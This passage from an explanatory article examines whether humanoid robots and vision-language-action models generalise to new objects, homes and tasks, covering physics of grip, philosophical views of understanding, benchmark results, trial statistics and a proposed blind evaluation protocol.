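Some results are more encouraging. In *HuMI* (2026), a humanoid squatted and picked up a bottle from the floor in 14 of 20 trials, though both the room and the bottle were new to it. The training demonstrations covered seven rooms and seven bottles, so this success may again owe a lot to varied training data. *UniT* (2026) reports that a real humanoid called IRON succeeded 23 percent of the time with new object shapes, and 63 percent after it had also trained on videos of people. However, those videos included the new shapes, which were missing only from the robot's own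 recordings.

*Nexus-VLA* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid succeeded 69 percent of the time with objects that had appeared only in human videos and 56 percent of the time with objects that had appeared nowhere in its training. The second figure is the better measure of transfer, and it is fairly high.

### A full carton of milk

A robot can see that an object has moved, but it usually can't see how heavy or slippery the object is. Yet those properties decide how hard it has to grip. If two fingers squeeze an object of mass m from opposite sides, each must press with a force of at least

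N = mg / 2μ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction between the fingers and the object. A carton ten times heavier needs ten times the grip, and so does one that is ten times more slippery. As *ViTacPhys* (2026) notes, stiffness matters too, because a soft object deforms if the robot squeezes too hard.

In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) made simulated containers 8 to 25 times heavier, raising a milk carton, for example, from 32 to 309 grams. For sealed containers, the only clue to the added weight was a word in the instruction, such as "full". For open ones, the camera image showed coffee or soup inside. Xu then compared how six VLAs moved just after gripping the heavier and the original versions of each object.

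People lift heavy things more slowly. Most of the VLAs lifted the full containers the same way as the lighter ones. SmolVLA slowed down when the instruction mentioned a full carton, but it slowed down about as much when the instruction mentioned an empty one, so it was reacting to the unfamiliar wording. Two other VLAs lifted visibly full containers faster.

This is good evidence that the models didn't plan for the weight, but failing to do so often did little harm. With sealed containers, the extra mass lowered the success rate by at most 8 percentage points compared with calling the same container empty. A strong arm with a firm grip can lift both cartons in the same way. Failing to adjust would matter more for a paper cup, which a robot can crush if it grips too hard and drop if it grips too lightly. Xu's lifting tests varied only mass, so they don't show whether the models adjust for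 slipperiness.

### Three views of understanding

Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether passing such tests would amount to understanding.

One view is that understanding a task consists only of being able to do it reliably and flexibly. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, Rodney Brooks argued that a robot does better to sense the world directly than to build a detailed model of it. His laboratory's robot Herbert collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them, so it didn't need to plan in advance where the can would be. Brooks thought that machines like this had no central control and that observers merely attributed it to them.

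The philosopher Daniel Dennett called much of what animals and computers do "competence without comprehension". Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of one. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences. On this account, a robot that can cope with enough changes to a scene needs nothing further to count as comprehending it, though one that copes with only a few has very little comprehension.

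Others argue that understanding requires an internal model that predicts consequences, as Yann LeCun did in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A person doesn't need to push many glasses off tables to know what will happen, and can decide against it without trying. LeCun thinks machines also need to predict consequences in order to plan and to learn new skills quickly. Brooks's Herbert would lack this ability even if it collected many cans.

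A third group holds that no behavioural test can be enough. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word. Searle considered the reply that a robot with cameras and arms would be different, and answered that the camera would only pass more symbols into the room. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list, and concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its behaviour.

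### Robots that predict

The view about prediction is the easiest of the three to turn into an engineering project. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts, though not every pixel of them. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that such models learn which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant, so they can ignore details such as the flicker of leaves.

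The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of an arm's movements. To plan, the robot needs a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new place. In simplified form, it looks for the movements a that minimise

‖P(z, a) − z_goal‖

where z is the model's internal summary of the current camera image, P(z, a) is the summary it predicts after the movements, and z_goal is the summary of the goal picture. This is model predictive control with a learned model in place of equations written by engineers. The system picked up and placed objects with arms in two laboratories without any training there.

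That demonstration shows that learned predictions can guide a robot, but not that a robot needs them. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) comes closer by comparing a model trained only on actions with versions that also learned to predict the future. All four ways of adding prediction improved success on standard LIBERO and on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Language models may also benefit from prediction. In *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), agents wrote a small predictive simulation in code before writing the robot's program. They beat ASPIRE on every group of LIBERO-PRO tasks when both used the same language model.

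Predicting future images doesn't guarantee robustness, though, and robots can do fairly well without it. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average score of 42 percent when objects swap places, twice π0.5's. But Singh and Kanjilal's model scored 59 percent without such prediction. *Robust-WAM* (2026) lists two predictive models that scored only 45 to 50 percent on LIBERO-Plus, far below π0.5.

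A defender of world models could fairly reply that reaching for a moved can doesn't require much foresight. A better test would be to ask the robot for the plate under a full cup. A robot that predicts the spill should move the cup first, even if no demonstration had included a cup on a plate.

### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also check what information a model contains. A probe is a very simple program that tries to read a fact from a neural network's internal activity. To test for weight, Xu fed seven VLAs instructions about different objects and recorded the resulting activity x for each. The probe takes two objects and calculates

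h = w·(xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

If h is positive, the probe predicts that object i is the heavier one. Xu fitted w and b on some objects and tested the probe on others. The probe was right about 69 percent of the time on average when it used the activity for the object's name, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did considerably better at identifying the object's type or material.

Training on robot data made weight harder to read from that activity than in the original vision-language models, but slightly easier to read from the activity for the camera image. Xu suggests that ordinary demonstrations do little to train a model to treat heavy and light objects differently.

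A probe can find information that the robot never uses, so interventions are stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues replaced part of π0.5's internal activity during a task with activity recorded during a different task in the same group. The hand ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and never did so without the replacement. The robot no longer completed the original task, but it never completed the other one. This part of the model's activity therefore helps determine which object the robot goes for, but replacing it isn't enough to make the robot carry out the other task.

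Singh and Kanjilal instead shuffled the positions in their model's list of objects and left the camera images correct. Success fell from 97 to 22 percent in the original layouts, where a memorised movement would have worked. This is convincing evidence that the model acts on the positions it receives.

The experiments bear on the three views in different ways.

| Experiment | Competence is enough | Prediction is necessary | Behaviour is never enough |
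| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altering the scene or request | Tests it directly | Weak evidence, unless success requires foresight | A pass settles nothing |
| Training with and without prediction | Matters only if success changes | Tests whether prediction helps | Doesn't touch it |
| Probing internal activity | Matters only if the robot uses the information | Can show what a model represents, but not that it uses it | Relevant to Block, not to Searle |
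| Changing internal activity or inputs | Explains the competence | Can test whether predictions guide the movement | Relevant to Block, not to Searle |

Experiments can test Block's argument because it concerns how a machine works inside. π0.5 resembles his lookup machine when it selects a familiar task, but it does more than look up a stored movement when it adjusts its reach to an object that has shifted. None of these experiments can test Searle's argument, since he could describe any result as more symbols. But he argued only that success doesn't prove understanding, so someone who accepts his argument can still count a hand closing on empty air as evidence that the robot doesn't understand what it is doing.

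## Designing a trial that could settle the question

A claim that a robot has general physical competence is about its behaviour, so a sceptic and an enthusiast could agree in advance on how to test it. They would have to settle how many attempts are enough, who chooses the tasks and what counts as human help. They might not be able to agree on a test of understanding, because people who agree with Searle won't accept any behavioural test of it.

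### How many successes are enough

Suppose a humanoid loads a dishwasher 20 times without a failure. Its true success rate could still be well below 100 percent, because a less reliable robot sometimes has a lucky run. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is p²⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when

p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

A robot that fails about one time in seven still has roughly a 5 percent chance of succeeding in 20 trials out of 20. A perfect score over 20 trials therefore gives a one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound of about 86 percent on the robot's true success rate.

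After n attempts with no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has lost none of 30 patients could still have a true death rate of nearly 10 percent.

The number of trials climbs steeply with the reliability that a developer wants to prove.

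| Success rate to be shown | Attempts with no failures | Attempts with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At ten minutes an attempt, the 2,995 clean trials in the bottom row would take about 500 hours.

Middling scores are even less precise. If a robot succeeds in five of ten attempts at a task, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026), which recommends at least 100 attempts for claims about a single task. Comparing two robots takes more attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that an evaluator needs about 356 with each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 70 percent success.

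Evaluators can save some of this work by giving partial credit and checking the results as they come in, under a stopping rule fixed beforehand. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a procedure that does both. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites a case in which evaluators needed 18 trials to establish a difference using partial credit and would have needed 80 with pass-or-fail scoring. These methods help evaluators find out which policy is better, but they don't help much in measuring how often a robot finishes the job, which is what customers will mostly care about.

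### When a thousand attempts are worth ninety

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. Robot trials often break this assumption. If glare from a kitchen window hides the dishwasher's handle, the robot may fail every attempt in that kitchen, and 50 attempts there would reveal little more than five.

Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent attempts the data are worth:

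n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number in each home, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same home. With 1,000 attempts spread evenly over 20 homes and a modest correlation of 0.2, n_eff is about 93. Spreading the same 1,000 attempts over 40 homes would raise it to about 172.

*Physical AI* lists shared operators and continuous operation as other sources of correlation. Continuous operation matters in factories because a part dropped at nine o'clock may still be in the way at ten. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark that runs without resets, therefore recommends treating each whole run as one observation unless the analysis otherwise accounts for the dependence. Similarly, a robot that picks up each of five unfamiliar mugs 100 times has been tested on only five unfamiliar objects.

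### Safeguards

A large trial can still mislead if the developer controls what goes into it. If outsiders choose the tasks, as in Holson's contest, the company can't list only what its robot can do, and if they also keep the tasks secret, it can't practise them beforehand.

Testing software on hidden room layouts can change which team wins. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest in simulated housework, teams develop their software on public layouts and the organisers retest leading entries on hidden ones. In 2025, the Robot Learning Collective team ranked fourth in complete successes on the public layouts and first on the hidden ones, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. The Huawei team's rate of complete successes fell from 12.8 to 7.6 percent.

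Evaluators also need to report every attempt. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, by the 2026 runners-up (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), reports that their system completed 40.9 percent of its attempts on the public layouts. The figure rose to 79.5 percent when they took the best result for each layout from all their past test runs, and they label that second figure as cherry-picked. A company that posted only its best takes would be publishing the same kind of result without disclosing the selection.

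Blinding means the evaluators don't know which model is controlling the robot. They make many small judgements during a trial, such as whether a towel counts as folded or whether to stop a risky movement, and evaluators who hope for a particular result may favour it without noticing.

A trial of general ability should also count any attempt that involves human help as a failure, and record what the person did. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, 38 teams entered a household event in a real apartment, where an unscheduled parcel delivery interrupted the chores. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that any human intervention turned the whole run into a remote-controlled one, which counted for half. That rule is sensible for a competition but too generous for a test of autonomy, because a skilled operator with a perfect run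 would beat an autonomous robot that did 45 percent of the work.

Finally, the sites should be new to the robot. Figure AI tried this in September 2026 by renting 30 homes around San Francisco Bay to test its Helix 2.5 model on a humanoid. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that an attempt failed if the task was only partly completed or needed a single safety intervention. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, in what 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes as a blind evaluation. A version without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9 percent.

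This is good evidence that the robot's skills transfer to new homes and objects, and far better than a video of one tidy bedroom. Chance couldn't plausibly explain a gap of 47 points, even if attempts in the same home were fairly strongly correlated. But the robot had trained on all three chores elsewhere, and Figure chose the chores and ran the trial itself, so the result is weak evidence that the robot can do a wide range of tasks.

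### What a demonstration video should disclose

Most people will go on judging robots by videos. Companies could make those videos much more useful by adding a caption that covers:

- who or what controlled the robot, including any remote help with a single step
- the playback speed
- where the cuts are
- how many takes the crew filmed, and how many succeeded
- whether the robot had trained on this task, with these objects or in this place

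The first item would have ended the argument about Tesla's water bottles in Miami. The last matters most for general ability.

Even a fully captioned video shows only one attempt. By the same formula as before, one success in one attempt gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/1), or 5 percent, on the success rate.

### Independent tests so far

In Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues' *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven universities tested seven policies on the same type of robot arm. A central server assigned each evaluator two policies without naming them. The evaluator then arranged a scene, chose a task and ran one policy after the other from closely matched starting positions, scoring each policy's progress and recording which one they preferred.

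The researchers collected 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on each task, which produced a full ranking based on 4,284 runs. The blind comparisons matched this full ranking more closely than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full ranking came from the same tasks as the comparisons. Still, the result supports the idea that varied tasks rank general policies better than standardised ones.

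A ranking can't show whether the top policy is good, since the best of seven might still fail most of the time. Letting evaluators choose the tasks also makes it hard to isolate why a policy failed. Atreya and colleagues hadn't tested what a dishonest evaluator could do. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises the study for giving no confidence intervals and no trial counts for each policy.

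A larger project extended the idea to several kinds of robot. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, report 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. They estimate each policy's ability θ and each task's difficulty β together, using

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A policy whose ability equals the task's difficulty should succeed half the time. If the difficulty is 3 points above its ability, it should succeed about 5 percent of the time. The formula prevents a policy from rising in the ranking just because it got easy tasks.

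No system succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any of six categories, such as stacking or handling cloth. Robots succeeded 30.7 percent of the time on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 percent of the time on those rated 9 or 10.

Nguyen and colleagues also separately tested five vision-language-action models on known tasks, after training each model on 100 demonstrations per task. The tasks for the Unitree G1 humanoid were putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging up keys. All 625 attempts failed, although operators had recorded the demonstrations on the same robot at the test site. Still, 25 failures in 25 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 11 percent on any one task.

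One of the models, π0.5, succeeded 93.6 percent of the time on a two-armed tabletop robot. The tasks were different, so the humanoid's body may not explain the whole gap, but a developer can't use results from tabletop arms to show that a humanoid works. The test also covers only five models, none of them from Figure, Tesla or Google DeepMind, and one small humanoid with simple grippers.

RoboColosseum employs up to 30 full-time operators, and its main study took 41 days. Even so, for its cheapest arm, two random halves of the sites agreed on which of two models was better only 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Several of the researchers had also helped build MolmoAct2, which beat the other four vision-language-action models in all six categories. Blinding protects against favouritism in the scoring, but not against any advantage a model gains from being tested on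 robots set up like those it was developed for.

BEHAVIOR avoids most of the labour by using simulation, where software checks whether each goal has been met. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks with 20 hidden layouts each, and a time limit of one and a half times the length of the average human demonstration. The winner completed 48.2 percent of attempts, up from 12.4 percent in 2025, when the winner had half as many tasks and more time.

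That is remarkable progress on long chores, but the contest hides only the layouts. Teams knew the tasks and received 200 demonstrations of each. The robot has two arms and wheels, so it never has to balance. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a ninth-place entry that handed 14 tasks to GPT-6 Astra, which first practised them on training layouts. Such agents make even simulated tests slow. Another team's system, also built on Astra, averaged more than 400 minutes per task for preparation and a single scored attempt, according to He and colleagues.

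The REAL-I challenge at a 2026 robotics conference took 48 teams through simulation, remote trials on real robots and an on-site final with three industrial jobs, according to 智东西's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026). One team earned full marks in the humanoid loading event. Three jobs are too few to test breadth, but the staged format is an inexpensive way to weed out software that works only in simulation.

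| Test | Robot | What was new to it | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboArena | One type of arm | Tasks and scenes | A ranking only |
| RoboColosseum, blind comparisons | Mostly arms | Tasks and sites | At most 13% in any category |
| RoboColosseum, known tasks | G1 humanoid | Object positions | 0 of 625, all models together |
| BEHAVIOR 2026 | Simulated, wheeled | Room layouts | 48.2% |
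| Figure's home trial | Figure 03 humanoid | Homes and objects | 237 of 420 |

None of these combines a humanoid, secret tasks, unfamiliar homes and outside evaluators.

### A protocol for one humanoid

A trial that combined them could run as follows. The exact numbers are negotiable, but both sides must accept them before the first attempt.

1. **Freeze the software.** The developer hands over four identical robots with one version of the software and gets no further access. If the software relies on a model in a data centre, evaluators monitor the connection so that no hidden operator can use it.
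2. **Choose the tasks.** A panel of sceptics and enthusiasts writes 200 household tasks within the robot's stated reach and strength. Ten adults try each one in an unfamiliar home, and the panel replaces any task that fewer than nine can finish in five minutes. It seals the list, and a lottery draws 60 tasks on the first morning. An auditor checks the training records and redraws any task the robot has practised.
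3. **Choose the homes.** A second lottery picks 60 homes from volunteers with no connection to the developer. The robot attempts ten tasks in each home, and each task comes up in ten homes, for 600 attempts. It gets five times as long as the adults took. In 120 attempts, an evaluator changes the scene partway through so that the robot has to move differently.
4. **Run two comparisons.** A skilled operator teleoperates the same robot through 120 of the attempts. Evaluators also run 20 tasks of the developer's choice, ten times each, at the developer's own site.
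5. **Score blind.** Scorers watch the recordings without knowing whether software or an operator was in control. Any human intervention fails the attempt, and so does a breakdown.
6. **Test repetition.** A lottery picks three tasks that worked in at least seven of their ten homes. The robot does each one 300 times, ten times in each of 30 homes. Here it may keep what it learns along the way, as a new employee would.

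The comparisons help explain why a robot fails. If the operator succeeds 95 percent of the time and the software 40 percent, the robot's hands are good enough and its software isn't. If both score 40 percent, the hardware is probably holding the software back. The runs at the developer's site show how much the success rate falls from familiar to unfamiliar conditions, which measures how well the robot's skills transfer.

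The robot has to meet all four marks.

| Measure | What evaluators count | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth | Tasks that work in at least 7 of 10 homes | 50 of 60 |
| Transfer | Successes on new tasks in new homes | Lower 95% bound above 80% |
| Reliability | Failures in 300 attempts at each repeated task | At most 8 |
| Independence | Attempts in which a person intervenes | At most 30 of 600 |

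To reach the transfer mark, a robot will probably need about 516 successes in 600 attempts, or 86 percent. If results correlate at 0.1 within a home and 0.3 within a task, the 600 attempts give about as much information as 130 independent ones, so the margin of error is about five points. The breadth mark prevents a robot from making up for a dozen tasks it cannot do with perfect scores on the others.

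Eight failures in 300 attempts would show that a robot is more than 95 percent reliable if the attempts were independent. They won't be entirely independent, and nine failures in a single home would be enough for the robot to fail the trial. That seems fair, because the family in that home would not call the robot reliable. Ninety-five percent is a modest standard, because the chance of failure grows with each step of a chore.

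The trial consists of 1,820 attempts. At 25 minutes each, including resets, four robots working 40 hours a week would finish in about five weeks. Two evaluators per robot would work a total of roughly 1,500 hours, which any company that plans to build thousands of robots can afford.

Even if no dangerous incident occurred in the 1,500 attempts in people's homes under software control, the trial would not show that the robot is safe. By the rule of three, the risk would be below about 0.2 percent per attempt. At that limit, a robot that does 20 chores a day would have an incident every 25 days on average. Showing that incidents happen less than once in ten years would take more than 200,000 attempts without an incident, so evidence of safety would have to come separately, from engineering analysis and long supervised use.

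After the trial, the panel publishes every recording and retires the 60 tasks it used, because developers will start training on them. It keeps the other 140 sealed for the next robot.
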